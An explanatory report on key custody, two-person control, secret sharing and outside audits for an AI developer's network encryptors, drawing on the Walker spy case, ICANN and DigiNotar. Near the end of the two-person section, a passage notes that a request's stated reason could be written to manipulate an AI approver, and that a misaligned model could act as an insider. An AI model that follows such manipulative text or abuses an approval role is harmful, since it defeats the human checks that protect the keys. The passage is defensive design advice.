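The Navy learned the value of requiring a second person from the case of John Walker, a warrant officer and communications specialist. He sold secrets to the Soviet Union for 18 years, first as a crypto custodian in Norfolk and later as a retiree, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). He made about $1 million. Neither his Top Secret clearance nor knowing that spies went to prison stopped him. The Virginian-Pilot (2020) reported that he faked the forms for his rescreening.

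After he retired in 1976, Walker relied on people he had recruited. The most important was his friend Jerry Whitworth, another Navy communications specialist. CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* describes the two as the ring's key members, both with access to cryptographic material.

*The Communications Security Material System* (Dillon, Fox and colleagues, 1992), written by four military officers studying at a Marine Corps school, reports that the Navy's rules had let one person access keys alone, and that this was how Walker stole them.

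Major Laura Heath reached a similar conclusion in a thesis on the Navy's broadcasts to its ships. Schneier (2009), in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, reprints the abstract. Heath found that background investigations were cursory and often late, that far too many people had access, and that the audits could not have detected copying even in theory. She also concluded that Walker's ring was exposed only because his former wife went to the FBI.

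Former Navy radiomen, commenting on an earlier post by Schneier (2005), said that Heath's thesis named the wrong encryption machine for the broadcasts. They were probably right, but the mistake does little to weaken her argument about custody, because Walker could be alone with the keys for either machine.

When the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, the Navy already required two people to be present whenever someone destroyed secret documents. A few weeks later, it ordered commanders to enforce this rule strictly, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*. The order suggests that some commanders had not been doing so.

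The Defense Department also set up a Security Review Commission, which reported that November. Its *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985) recommended that, with some exceptions, employees should not work alone where Top Secret material was used or stored. It also called for a special program for people with continuing access to large amounts of cryptographic information, or to its most sensitive uses.

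The Navy banned single-person access to classified keying material from the moment an account collected it until its destruction. Dillon and colleagues say this was a response to the Walker case. A national instruction on controlling Top Secret keys followed on May 2, 1989, according to a list on STIG Viewer. The date is consistent with a reaction to Walker, but the evidence for a direct link is much stronger for the Navy's rule.

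Two-person integrity would have made Walker's method much harder, because a colleague would have had to look away or join in each time. It might not have stopped him, since he was good at recruiting. But he and an accomplice would have needed to work in the same account, on the same shift, with access to different locks, and sailors do not usually choose their own postings.

### Rebuilding a key from any three of seven shares

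A simple way to split a key between two people is to give one of them a random number of the same length and the other the key combined with that number. Neither part reveals anything alone. Cutting a 128-bit key in half would be a mistake, because each person would have only 64 bits left to guess, which a state could do. With either method, if both parts are necessary, losing a smart card that holds one of them makes the key unrecoverable.

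Threshold secret sharing avoids this problem. The company splits the key into n shares, and any k of them are enough to rebuild it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. The following example shares the number 31 among seven custodians so that any three can recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 97, a prime number, which means each result is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 97.

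1. A computer picks two random numbers, in this case 17 and 5, and uses them to form the curve f(x) = 31 + 17x + 5x² mod 97. The secret is the value of the curve at x = 0.
2. It gives each custodian one point on the curve. Custodian 1 gets f(1) = 53. Custodians 2 to 7 get 85, 30, 82, 47, 22 and 7.
3. It erases the secret and the two random numbers.
4. When the company needs the secret, any three custodians pool their points. Only one curve of this type passes through three given points, so they can work out its value at 0. Custodians 2, 4 and 6 calculate 3 × 85 − 3 × 82 + 22 = 31.

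The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which custodians are present. Two custodians learn nothing about the secret, because for every number from 0 to 96, exactly one curve passes through their two points and has that number at x = 0. Every value therefore remains equally likely. To require four custodians instead of three, the computer would add a random x³ term. A real key needs a much larger prime, usually of 256 bits or more, but the steps are the same.

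The computer that splits a key into shares holds the whole key, and so does any computer that recombines them. Someone who controls either one can copy the key without corrupting any custodian, so both steps should happen inside an HSM. Many HSMs store the shares on smart cards and use them to authorize an operation or decrypt a backup, so the custodians never see the key.

With threshold signatures, the complete key never has to exist in one place, even briefly. Each custodian's device uses its own share of the key to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature that any encryptor can check. Fewer commercial products support this, and a developer should be wary of building its own.

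### How many people to require

Suppose a company has seven custodians, and there is a 2 percent chance that an adversary has subverted any given one of them. If each can use the key alone, the chance that the key is exposed is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13.2 percent. If three must act together and the seven are independent of each other, the chance is

P = Σ C(7, i) × 0.02ⁱ × 0.98⁷⁻ⁱ, for i from 3 to 7

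where C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from seven. This comes to about 0.026 percent, roughly 500 times lower.

Requiring more people also makes it harder to use the key. The last column of this table is based on an assumed 20 percent chance that each custodian is unavailable on a given day because of travel, illness or a holiday.

| Custodians who must act together, out of seven | Chance that the key is exposed | Chance that too few are available |
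|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.79% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.026% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0005% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.000006% | 14.8% |

Requiring three of seven people is a good compromise on these numbers. If the company required five, about one attempt in seven would fail for lack of people, and staff would soon look for a way around the rule. A smaller developer could require two of four, with a 0.23 percent chance of exposure and a 2.7 percent chance of too few people being available.

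The five-site developer needs a separate group for each of its two certificate authorities. With seven people in each group, it would have to find and vet 14.

### When the custodians are not independent

The 0.026 percent figure is far too optimistic for a real company, because the seven custodians know each other, work for the same employer, and use the same computer systems. Any of these connections can let an adversary who has compromised one custodian compromise others.

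Walker recruited his friend, his brother and his son. If a subverted custodian has a 10 percent chance of recruiting each of the other six, the chance that at least two of them join is about 11.4 percent. Multiplying that by the 13.2 percent chance that someone is subverted in the first place gives about 1.5 percent, nearly 60 times the figure for independent subversion.

Sharing a manager can have a similar effect, so the payment-card industry's PIN rules restrict it. Requiring several keys also protects less when one company controls too many of them. Ronin, a cryptocurrency network built for an online game, required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. One company, Sky Mavis, controlled four and could still use a fifth under a temporary permission that nobody had canceled. In March 2022, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea broke into Sky Mavis and took more than $500 million.

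The approval system itself may be the weakest part that the approvers share. In February 2025, several employees of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, approved what looked like a routine transfer. Hackers had tampered with the software that displayed it, so the employees unknowingly gave them control of the account. Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, and the FBI again blamed North Korea.

If there is a 0.5 percent chance that someone has compromised the approval system, the total chance of exposure in the three-of-seven example is about 0.53 percent, 20 times the figure for independent compromises. Requiring five people instead of three would only reduce it to about 0.5 percent. Choosing custodians with different managers and sites, and letting each check the request on a separate device, would help more.

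These cryptocurrency cases are closer to an AI developer's situation than they may seem. In both, a state's hackers attacked a private company that used a quorum (a minimum number of people who must agree), and they did not have to break the quorum's mathematics.

### Guarding operations instead of rooms

The Navy's rule was hard to follow. A retired Navy cryptologist who commented on Schneier's 2005 post called it a "scheduling nightmare" because every unit had to divide its people into those who knew the outer combination and those who knew the inner one, and always have someone available from each group. Dillon and colleagues complained that ground troops lacked the people and safes to comply. They had reason to stress the burden because they wanted the rules changed, but the Navy did grant waivers to tactical units.

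A private developer would pay even more to keep two people in the key room at each of five sites around the clock. That takes 2 × 168 × 5 = 1,680 person-hours a week, or 42 full-time staff working 40 hours each, plus several more to cover holidays and illness.

Requiring two or more people only for dangerous operations takes much less staff time. Suppose each of the two authorities holds a three-hour session every quarter to issue certificates, with five people present. That takes 120 person-hours a year. Signing each authority's weekly list of canceled certificates takes another 78 in total, if three people spend 15 minutes on each list. Together that is about 200 person-hours a year, compared with more than 87,000 for the guards.

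The rooms still need locks, alarms and cameras. But if an HSM cannot sign without a quorum, nobody has to stay in the locked room with it. Two people need to be present only when someone opens the room or a cabinet. Similarly, the government does not require anyone to stay beside a shut safe that has two combination locks.

### The internet's root-zone key ceremonies

ICANN, the private nonprofit that coordinates the Domain Name System, has run a quorum of this kind since 2010. The system translates names such as example.com into network addresses, and its top level is called the root zone. ICANN holds the key at the top of the chain of signatures that lets computers check the answers. Someone who stole this key could use it to help send users to false addresses.

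ICANN keeps HSMs with this key at two sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven volunteers called crypto officers, and at least three must take part before the HSM will sign. The officers come from the internet's technical community in many countries, do not work for ICANN, and do not need a security clearance. Each officer holds the physical key to a deposit box containing smart cards. The box sits inside a safe that ICANN's staff must open for the officer, and the staff cannot open the box themselves.

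The group normally meets four times a year. It follows a written script, and anyone can watch online. A separate group of seven people holds shares that protect the backup, and five of them would have to cooperate to restore it.

In February 2020, ICANN postponed a key-signing ceremony because a safe would not open, and a locksmith had to drill it. Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers at home, so some of them sent their box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. The staff signed enough material for nine months in one session so they wouldn't have to repeat it soon. This was a sensible way to keep the internet's signatures valid, and ICANN did it openly, but during that session its own employees had everything they needed to use the key.

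ICANN's experience is good evidence that a private body can run a quorum for many years without clearances. It is weaker evidence that the quorum would defeat a state, because outsiders don't know whether a state has seriously tried to break it. A developer could copy ICANN's script, separate safes and outside officers. It would not want to broadcast the meeting, but could still record it.

### What AI developers say they do

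Anthropic has publicly supported two-party control since 2023, when its essay *Frontier Model Security* argued that nobody should have permanent access to critical systems. An employee would instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a reason. In May 2025, the company listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among the protections for ASL-3, the third level of its safety scale.

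OpenAI published a similar account in 2024, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. OpenAI staff request access through an internal service called AccessManager, which can require more than one person to approve access to sensitive resources such as model weights.

Both companies focus on the weights, and neither document states who must approve issuing a certificate to a network encryptor or restoring a backup of an authority key. Anthropic's 2023 principle is broad enough to cover these operations, and either company may already apply it to them without saying so. A company has good reason not to publish the names or number of its key custodians, but it could say whether it requires two people for operations on link keys.

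Anthropic also said its ASL-3 protections were not meant to stop employees compromised by a state, or what it called sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had access to systems that process weights or could request it. That standard would not cover an HSM administrator working for a foreign intelligence service. Two-party control might still stop such an administrator, but Anthropic did not claim that it would. Both companies wrote these accounts more than a year ago and may have tightened their controls since.

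### The SL5 draft's rule

The March 2026 draft of the SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) includes NIST's rule on dual authorization as control AC-3(2) and has each company decide which privileged commands need it. The draft tells companies to emphasize operations that involve the most valuable models or the cryptographic keys protecting them. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in any operation on weights, and companies must enforce the rule by technical means, through split knowledge or an approval system.

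A company could read this narrowly, because the links between sites carry mostly research code and the requirement for a SenL-5 custodian mentions only weights. The developer would be wise to include the link keys anyway. For the five-site network, the commands that need two people should include:

- signing a certificate for an encryptor
- making or restoring a backup of an authority key
- adding an HSM administrator or changing the size of the quorum
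- loading a pre-shared key
- setting an encryptor to pass traffic without encrypting it
- installing new firmware on an encryptor or HSM.

Many encryptors let one administrator change any setting, so the last few commands may need a separate system that holds the administrator's password and releases it only after two people approve.

A separate control, PE-2(3), requires two authorized people to be present at all times in the secure areas that the draft calls Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues call this two-person integrity, but it is closer to the Air Force's no-lone zone, because neither person has to understand or check what the other is doing. The wording is also ambiguous. If it means that two people must always be there, the control requires at least the 42 staff calculated above. If it means only that nobody may be there alone, the room can be empty, and far fewer staff are needed.

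Even the less demanding reading would prevent researchers from staying late alone, because every place where staff can use the secure network, including offices, has to be a Red Zone. A developer might accept this restriction for a room with an HSM but seek an exception for ordinary desks.

### How the second approval fails

The most common failure is that the approver agrees to everything. Someone who receives 60 requests a day will soon stop reading them. In its discussion of the control, NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, which may also keep approvers alert. But the best remedy is to ask for approval rarely. An authority in the five-site example makes about 72 signatures a year, so the approver has time to compare each certificate with the register. The approver should do this on their own computer, because a requester who controls the screen can show a different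 certificate from the one the HSM is about to sign.

A witness may also be present but unable to verify the operation. The U.S. Air Force let units in the field use a witness without the right clearance when destroying keys, but that witness could look only at the front cover. He could therefore attest only that someone had destroyed a document with that cover. A company has the same problem if it asks a receptionist to watch an engineer restore a backup, because the receptionist is unlikely to understand the steps.

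Many companies keep an emergency account that one person can use alone, because a link may fail at 3 a.m. while the second approver is asleep, and the company loses money every minute it is down. An adversary can cause an outage to get someone to use that account. A better rule lets any one person shut down a link or suspend a certificate but requires two to issue a new certificate. The company can also keep a few spare encryptors at each site, under two locks and with certificates already installed, so that replacing a broken device does not require a signature at night. If the company must have an emergency account, it should split the password between two people and treat every use as an incident.

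The administrators of an approval system can often defeat it by adding an approver, resetting a colleague's login or changing the number of approvals required from two to one. If the system logs in to the HSM with its own password, anyone who can read that password can also skip the approvals. The HSM should therefore count the approvals, using each custodian's own smart card, and it should require a full quorum to change the number of approvals required. For operations that an HSM cannot control, the people who run the approval system should not also administer the encryptors.

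A newer problem is that companies may be tempted to count an AI agent as the second person. NIST's control calls for two authorized individuals, and an agent may not be independent of the first person, though it reads every request, works at night and doesn't get bored. If the engineer making the request can change the agent's instructions, he is in effect approving his own request. If the requester is also an agent running the same model, a trick that misleads one may well mislead the other.

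An attacker could also write the reason attached to a request so that it manipulates the agent. Thiergart and colleagues consider the best current methods of detecting such manipulation insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. The draft's insider threats include misaligned models, so an agent that approves certificates could be one of the insiders the second person is supposed to catch.

A safer use is to let an agent refuse a request but never approve one. It could compare a new certificate with the register and, if the encryptor's serial number does not match any purchase, block the signature until people review the request. OpenAI's 2024 account describes a similar arrangement, in which GPT-4 suggested which access an employee should request and people had to approve it where the policy required. If an agent makes the request, the person who gave it the task should not be one of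 the approvers, because the request and the approval in the log would then both trace back to the same person.

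## Having outsiders check the keys and the records

Two-person rules make theft harder, but the people who follow them and the manager who reports on them all work for the same company. The government sends inspectors from outside the unit that holds the keys. A developer has to hire its own outside inspectors and decide in advance what they may see and what happens if they find a problem.

### How the government audits an account

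A certified auditor examines every U.S. Navy account at least once every 24 months, according to the commanders' handbook from the Naval Communications Security Material System. The Navy has 11 audit teams around the world, according to the same office's web page, *CMS Assistance and Audit*. Under the Navy's 2017 audit manual, auditors may not audit accounts in their own unit. They need a clearance at least as high as the account's most sensitive material and at least a year's experience as a custodian or main alternate. They must also watch one audit and carry out two under supervision.

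The team contacts the unit's superior command at least 90 days before the audit is due. Army audits are usually scheduled too, but they may be unannounced, according to *Comsec Account Audits*, an Army training text. Unannounced audits are better for catching a thief, because 90 days' notice gives someone who has taken a key plenty of time to put it back.

Army auditors physically count everything charged to the account, including items that users have signed for. NIST's 2015 glossary entry *COMSEC account audit* gives a less demanding national definition. The auditor must see every Top Secret key marked CRYPTO, physical or electronic, wherever it is, but may check only a random sample of everything else.

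The count is useful because the auditor can look for missing items using a list that the custodian did not write. The central office keeps its own books, and *Comsec Accountability* describes the Army's as a "continuous and exact record". A Navy auditor also picks at least three items from the shelf and checks that the account's records show them as on hand, which can find items that nobody recorded. Between audits, Navy accounts submit an electronic inventory every month and count their material twice a year.

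The auditor can also ask staff to demonstrate a task, such as destroying a key or reviewing an audit trail. The Navy's checklist sorts most failures into three grades. Letting one person know both combinations to a two-person safe is a COMSEC incident, the worst grade. Leaving a password on the key workstation unchanged for more than 90 days is a "practice dangerous to security". An incomplete visitors' register is an administrative error.

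An account fails if the auditor finds one incident, three dangerous practices or too many major administrative errors (more than 10 for an account with up to 120 items). Problems the unit reported before the audit don't count unless they still exist. A developer should copy this exemption because it gives custodians a reason to report their own mistakes.

The auditor tells the commanding officer immediately about serious problems and states in the written report whether the unit may keep holding classified keys. The unit has 30 days to correct what the auditor found. If it failed the audit, another follows within 90 days, unless the auditor, the central office and the unit's superior accept proof that it has fixed everything. A failing grade does not automatically stop the unit from using its keys. Defense Department inspectors later ask for the last inspection report and check that somebody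 is correcting the problems it lists, according to the June 2026 checklist on STIG Viewer.

The government has similar powers over cleared companies, which must also inspect themselves each year. Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, inspectors may arrive unannounced, examine any area or container the company controls, interview employees in private and ask for personnel and security records. A company that turned them away would lose its eligibility for classified work.

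### Why the auditor should count every key

Suppose that nobody can find two of the 42 keys on the five-site developer's register, and an auditor checks 10 entries at random. The first missing key escapes the sample with probability 32/42, because 32 entries go unchecked. The second then escapes with probability 31/41. The chance of missing both is

(32 ÷ 42) × (31 ÷ 41) = 992 ÷ 1,722, or about 57.6 percent.

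The auditor therefore finds at least one of them only about 42 percent of the time.

| Entries checked, out of 42 | Chance of finding a problem if 1 key is missing | If 2 are missing | If 4 are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 42% | 68% |
| 21 | 50% | 76% | 95% |
| 33 | 79% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 42 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If two of the 42 keys are missing, an auditor has to check 33 entries for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and might as well check all 42. In a sample of ten, always including the two authority keys is sensible, but it leaves only eight places for the 40 device keys. If both missing keys are device keys, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 36 percent.

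A developer needs to know about even a single missing key, so sampling suits it less well than it suits an auditor estimating an error rate across thousands of invoices. Checking a fresh sample of 10 every quarter would find at least one of the two missing keys within a year about 89 percent of the time, but a thief might have had most of that year to use a missing key.

A full count also takes little auditor time at this scale. Each of the five sites has eight encryptors, and the only other items are the HSMs and four backups. Two auditors spending a day at each site would need 10 person-days, plus travel. The ten-site network described earlier has only 18 encryptors per site.

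### A checklist for a private audit

A complete count cannot reveal a copied key, so the auditor also has to compare logs. An annual audit of the five-site network could go as follows.

1. **Count the keys.** Start from the purchasing records and the HSMs' lists of certificates, and use the custodian's register only for comparison. See every encryptor, HSM and sealed backup, and read the serial number and key fingerprint from the device itself. Then walk along the racks at each site and look for encryptors that are not on the register.
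2. **Trace every signature.** Each authority should have made about 72 signatures in the year. Match each one to a request, the people who approved it and an entry in the register.
3. **Compare the HSM log with the encryptors.** Collect the fingerprints of the certificates that the encryptors have accepted. A certificate that appears there but not in the HSM's log suggests that someone has signed it with a copy of the authority key.
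4. **Compare the HSM log with the door log.** If the company allows signing only in the HSM room, a signature made while the room was empty means that someone had remote access.
5. **Check the quorum.** Read the number of required approvals from the HSM, and match each smart card to an appointment letter. Ask about any change since the last audit.
6. **Test the destruction evidence.** For every retired authority key, backup and pre-shared key, see the erase report or the contractor's receipt and question the two witnesses separately. A sample is enough for old device keys. Then check on the running encryptors that they no longer accept a retired authority.
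7. **Interview people alone.** Speak to each custodian, alternate and HSM administrator, and to at least one engineer who loads pre-shared keys. Ask them to demonstrate the procedure. Also try to reach anyone who left one of these jobs during the year, since a former employee has less to fear from a manager.
8. **Reopen the last report.** Check that the company has corrected each earlier finding.

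Auditors become insiders for the length of the job. Their working papers show where every device is and who controls it, which would help a spy as much as the register would. The company should therefore vet auditors as thoroughly as custodians, keep the working papers on site and give auditors read-only access. Auditors should never hold a smart card that counts toward the quorum.

The company should also agree beforehand which findings would require it to stop using a key, because executives will be reluctant to make that decision once a problem has been found.

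| Finding | Immediate action |
|---|---|
| A certificate that nobody can trace to an approved request | Stop signing with that authority, block the certificate and start building a new authority |
| A missing authority-key backup, or one with a broken seal | Treat the authority key as stolen and replace it |
| One person who can meet the quorum alone | Stop signing until the company has reissued the cards |
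| A missing encryptor or device key | Cancel its certificate the same day |
| A pre-shared key that still exists after its recorded destruction | If any link still uses it, replace it there, and find out who could have copied it |
| An encryptor that is not on the register | Disconnect it until somebody explains it |
| A late inventory or a missing signature | Correct it within 30 days |

Stopping signatures causes little disruption, because the links keep running on their existing certificates and the authority issues only about 20 new ones a year. It also makes sense as a first response because the company can do it without proving a theft. Replacing an authority takes longer, and cutting a link stops people's work, so the company should take those steps only when it has evidence that someone else could impersonate its devices.

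An outside auditor cannot order any of this, so the contract should require the auditor to report such findings to the board and the head of security on the same day. Custodians should be allowed to stop signing without an executive's permission. An executive who wants signing to resume before the company has fixed the problem should have to say so in writing.

### What existing outside checks cover

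AI developers already pay for some outside checks. The most common is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Companies can also have their system for managing security certified under ISO 27001, an international standard. OpenAI and Anthropic advertise both to business customers. A developer decides which systems are in scope and largely writes the controls that the auditor tests, so it can get a clean report that doesn't cover its network encryptors. It could also add key custody to its controls and have the same accountants test it.

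In FIPS 140-3 validation, an accredited laboratory tests a cryptographic module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart issue the certificate. The certificate is good evidence that an HSM resists tampering, but validation doesn't check whether the customer stores all of the smart cards in one place.

The audits of public certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites, are much closer to what a developer needs. The CA/Browser Forum's rules require an outside audit at least once a year, with no gaps between the periods covered, and the authority must publish the result, normally within three months. When staff create a new root key, the one at the top of an authority's chain, the auditor watches or reviews a video of it. The rules also require at least two people in trusted roles to back up or restore an authority's private key.

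| Outside check | What it tests | Who pays | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government COMSEC audit | Keys, records, rooms and people | The government | Access, and correction of findings, as a condition of holding the keys |
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | Controls within a scope that the company chooses | The company | Nothing beyond the contract, though the auditor can refuse a clean result |
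| FIPS 140-3 validation | The design of a cryptographic module | The manufacturer | Nothing from the user, though NIST can withdraw the certificate |
| Public certificate authority audit | The authority's keys, staff, systems and certificates | The authority | Correction of findings, because browsers can stop trusting the authority |

A developer's own certificate authorities sign certificates only for its own encryptors, so browser makers don't require audits of them. The developer can still hire one of the firms that audit public authorities and ask it to apply the same criteria. This is probably the best check the developer can buy for the two authority keys. The audit would have to be extended to cover the 40 device keys and any pre-shared keys, since these auditors normally concentrate on the authority.

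### An audited authority that failed

The case of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, shows that passing an audit doesn't prove a company's keys are safe. PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified DigiNotar under a European standard for certificate authorities, and the Dutch government used its certificates. In June 2011, an intruder broke into its network. In July, he used its keys to sign false certificates, including one for Google's websites, which somebody then used to spy on people in Iran. Investigators from the security firm Fox-IT later found 531 false certificates and concluded that the Google one had been used against about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them Iranian.

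DigiNotar kept its certificate authority keys in HSMs, but the intruder could use them without taking them out because he controlled the servers that sent the HSMs signing requests. The keys must have been active at the time, and DigiNotar could not produce records showing when staff had activated most of them with smart cards. Fox-IT also found that all the certificate authority servers were in one Windows domain, so one weak administrator password gave access to all of them. Somebody had tampered with the logs, which were stored on the same servers.

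A full count would have found every key in its place. Steps 3 and 4 of the checklist address this kind of attack. If an HSM signs a certificate while its room is empty, comparing the signing record with the door log reveals a remote intruder. The DigiNotar attack became public because the intruder did not control the computers that received his certificates. Google's Chrome browser had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, and in late August it warned a user in Iran, who posted the warning on a public forum. DigiNotar had discovered the intrusion in July and canceled the false certificates it could find, but had not told the public.

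DigiNotar's failure doesn't show that the audit caused it or that audits are useless, because the auditors visited before the attack and a certificate authority can deteriorate between visits. But a tester who checked whether one password could reach all of the signing servers would have found the weakness in an afternoon. A developer should pay for that kind of test as well as a review of its records, and should have the testers try to get a certificate signed without approval.

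### Browser distrust as a sanction

Within days of the warning, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft removed DigiNotar from the lists of authorities that their software accepts, which made its certificates nearly worthless. The Dutch government took over the company's operations, and a Dutch court declared it bankrupt on September 20, about three weeks after the false Google certificate became public. The browser makers' decision destroyed the business, and they needed no statute, clearance or court order to make it.

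Browser makers have since used the same sanction against authorities that had not lost control of a key. Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large American authority, after years of broken rules and unkept promises to improve. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor. Browser makers can also punish auditors. After catching WoSign, a Chinese authority, backdating certificates in 2016, Mozilla announced that it would no longer accept audits from WoSign's auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young.

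Browsers can punish a certificate authority by withdrawing their approval, because its certificates are worthless without it. The encryptors on a developer's private links accept the company's own authorities without outside approval. The nearest substitutes for the browsers are businesses that a developer needs, such as cloud providers, insurers and large customers. They could require an annual custody audit in their contracts and ask for its date, the auditor's name and the number of unresolved findings, without seeing the key register. But a cloud provider that earns billions of dollars from a developer is unlikely to end the contract over a late inventory.

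### Audit laws and promises in 2026

Governments and companies announced several kinds of outside scrutiny for AI developers in 2026. None is mainly about keys, but their scope might include key custody.

President Trump signed the White House accord of September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Key custody is an internal control in the ordinary sense, so an auditor could examine it under the accord. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Unless a company names its link keys in the auditor's instructions, the auditor will probably focus on the models.

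The Illinois bill SB 315 deals with outside audits of large AI developers. It covers catastrophic risk from the models, so auditors would examine key custody mainly where it bears on a developer's promises about protecting its weights. They could test a published commitment to two-person control of link keys, but not a promise of "industry-leading security." A law like this could therefore discourage specific promises unless it also sets a minimum standard.

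California's AB 1405 provides for a public registry of people who audit AI systems, which could help a developer or its customers avoid an unqualified firm. It does not require anyone to audit key custody. A registered auditor may never have seen a key ceremony, and a specialist in HSMs and safes may not count as an AI auditor. A developer hiring someone to check its keys and records should look first for experience with certificate authorities or COMSEC accounts, and treat registration as a secondary qualification.

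Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This could solve the problem of access, since an evaluator who is there every week can turn up at the HSM room without warning. However, the evaluators will probably focus on the models and may know little about HSMs. The companies could add a custody specialist to each team, who would need the same vetting as a custodian. The rest of the team might need it too if they work near the keys.

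Of the four, the embedded evaluators look the most promising for checking custody, because they come closest to inspectors who can arrive unannounced. But they are there with the company's permission, and it can limit what they see.

### Sites that approve themselves

The SL5 draft has the same weakness in its rules for buildings. It borrows its construction rules from the government's standard for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. A government official approves such a room before anyone uses it, but Thiergart and colleagues give that job to the company's own chief security officer or the site's security manager. They list as an open question whether private self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation.

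A security chief's signed approval of a secure facility provides some assurance, because the chief will probably read the construction reports before signing and can be held responsible for the approval later. But the same person may have chosen the contractor and promised the chief executive an opening date. A site security manager's approval provides even less assurance, because he would be certifying his own workplace. The approval also covers the room that holds the hardware security modules (HSMs), so a mistake there weakens every custody rule that depends on a locked door.

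A developer could require an outside assessor, chosen by the board, to inspect the walls, alarms and locks before the security chief signs off on the key room. Former government accreditors would be obvious candidates. The inspection should happen before the first key arrives, since it is far easier to delay opening a room than to close one that the company's links already depend on.

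## Penalties for a custodian who copies or sells a key

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor's employee must be briefed on the criminal penalties for disclosing classified COMSEC information before seeing it. The briefing covers 18 U.S.C. 793, 794 and 798. An AI developer can brief its own custodians in the same way, but those three statutes will rarely apply to them, so it needs to know which other criminal laws do.

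### The crimes in a COMSEC briefing

| Section | Conduct | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 793 | Copying, passing on or losing material about the national defense | For copying, intent or reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation. For passing on material that the person holds lawfully, willfulness. For losing it, gross negligence | 10 years |
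| 794 | Giving such material to a foreign government, or trying to | Intent or reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in narrow cases |
| 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes and cryptographic systems | Knowing and willful disclosure to an unauthorized person | 10 years |

Section 794 allows the death penalty in narrow cases, including crimes that directly concern cryptographic information, so a custodian who sold government keys to a foreign service could in principle be executed. The United States has not executed anyone for espionage since Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953.

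Section 793 also makes it a crime for a custodian to lose a defense key through gross negligence, or to fail to promptly tell his superior when he knows one is missing, even if he meant no harm. None of the laws that protect a company's keys makes either a crime.

Only section 798 depends on classification. It covers information about the codes, cryptographic equipment or communications intelligence of the United States or a foreign government, and only if a US government agency has specifically restricted that information for national security reasons. A developer's authority key meets neither condition, because the network belongs to a company and no agency has restricted the key.

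Sections 793 and 794 use an older phrase, "relating to the national defense", and do not mention classification. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read the phrase broadly to include the armed forces and related activities of national preparedness. A prosecutor could argue that a model the military uses, and the keys guarding it, are part of that preparedness.

The defense would have the better argument in most espionage cases over a developer's key, because courts have usually applied espionage law to information that the government itself keeps secret. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the US aviation industry, because he had gathered the information from sources the government had left open. Only the company keeps a developer's key secret. The prosecution's case would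 be much stronger if the key protected communications for Defense Department work.

### A copied authority key and no stolen weights

Suppose an engineer at the five-site developer created one of the two authority keys on a laptop and then imported it into the HSM. The custodian finds the old file, copies it to a memory stick and gives it to an officer of a foreign intelligence service. A colleague reports him the next day. The foreign service has not used the key, and nobody has taken any weights or code.

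The company cannot prosecute a custodian who copies or sells a key. It can only report him to the FBI and hand over its records. Federal prosecutors then decide whether to charge him, and they would have several laws to choose from.

| Law | Is giving away the key enough? | Proof needed | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage, 18 U.S.C. 1831 | Yes, if the key is a trade secret. If not, prosecutors can charge an attempt to steal what the links carry | Intent or knowledge that a foreign government or its agent would benefit | 15 years and $5 million |
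| Trade-secret theft, 18 U.S.C. 1832 | Same as above | Intent to benefit someone else economically, and intent or knowledge that the owner would be harmed | 10 years and $250,000 |
| Computer fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1030 | Possibly, as trafficking in a password or "similar information" | Intent to defraud | 1 year for a first offense |
| Acting as a foreign government's agent, 18 U.S.C. 951 | Yes, and prosecutors need not show that the key was secret | An agreement to work under the government's direction, without notifying the Attorney General | 10 years |
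| Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4819 | Only if some of the traffic needs a license to go to that recipient | Willfulness, and knowledge that the key would release the traffic | 20 years and $1 million |
| Breach of contract | Yes, if the contract forbids it | The breach and the loss it caused, as more likely than not | Damages |

Section 951 seems the best fit for this case. The offense depends on the custodian's relationship with the foreign service, so the jury would not have to decide what an unused key is worth. But prosecutors would need evidence of an agreement between them, such as messages or payments, which a company's custody records do not contain.

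### Whether a key is a trade secret

Under 18 U.S.C. 1839, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect and that has independent economic value because other people don't know it. The appointment letters, the register and the quorum would be good evidence of reasonable measures. Economic value is harder to show, because a key is a random number that is valuable only for what it opens.

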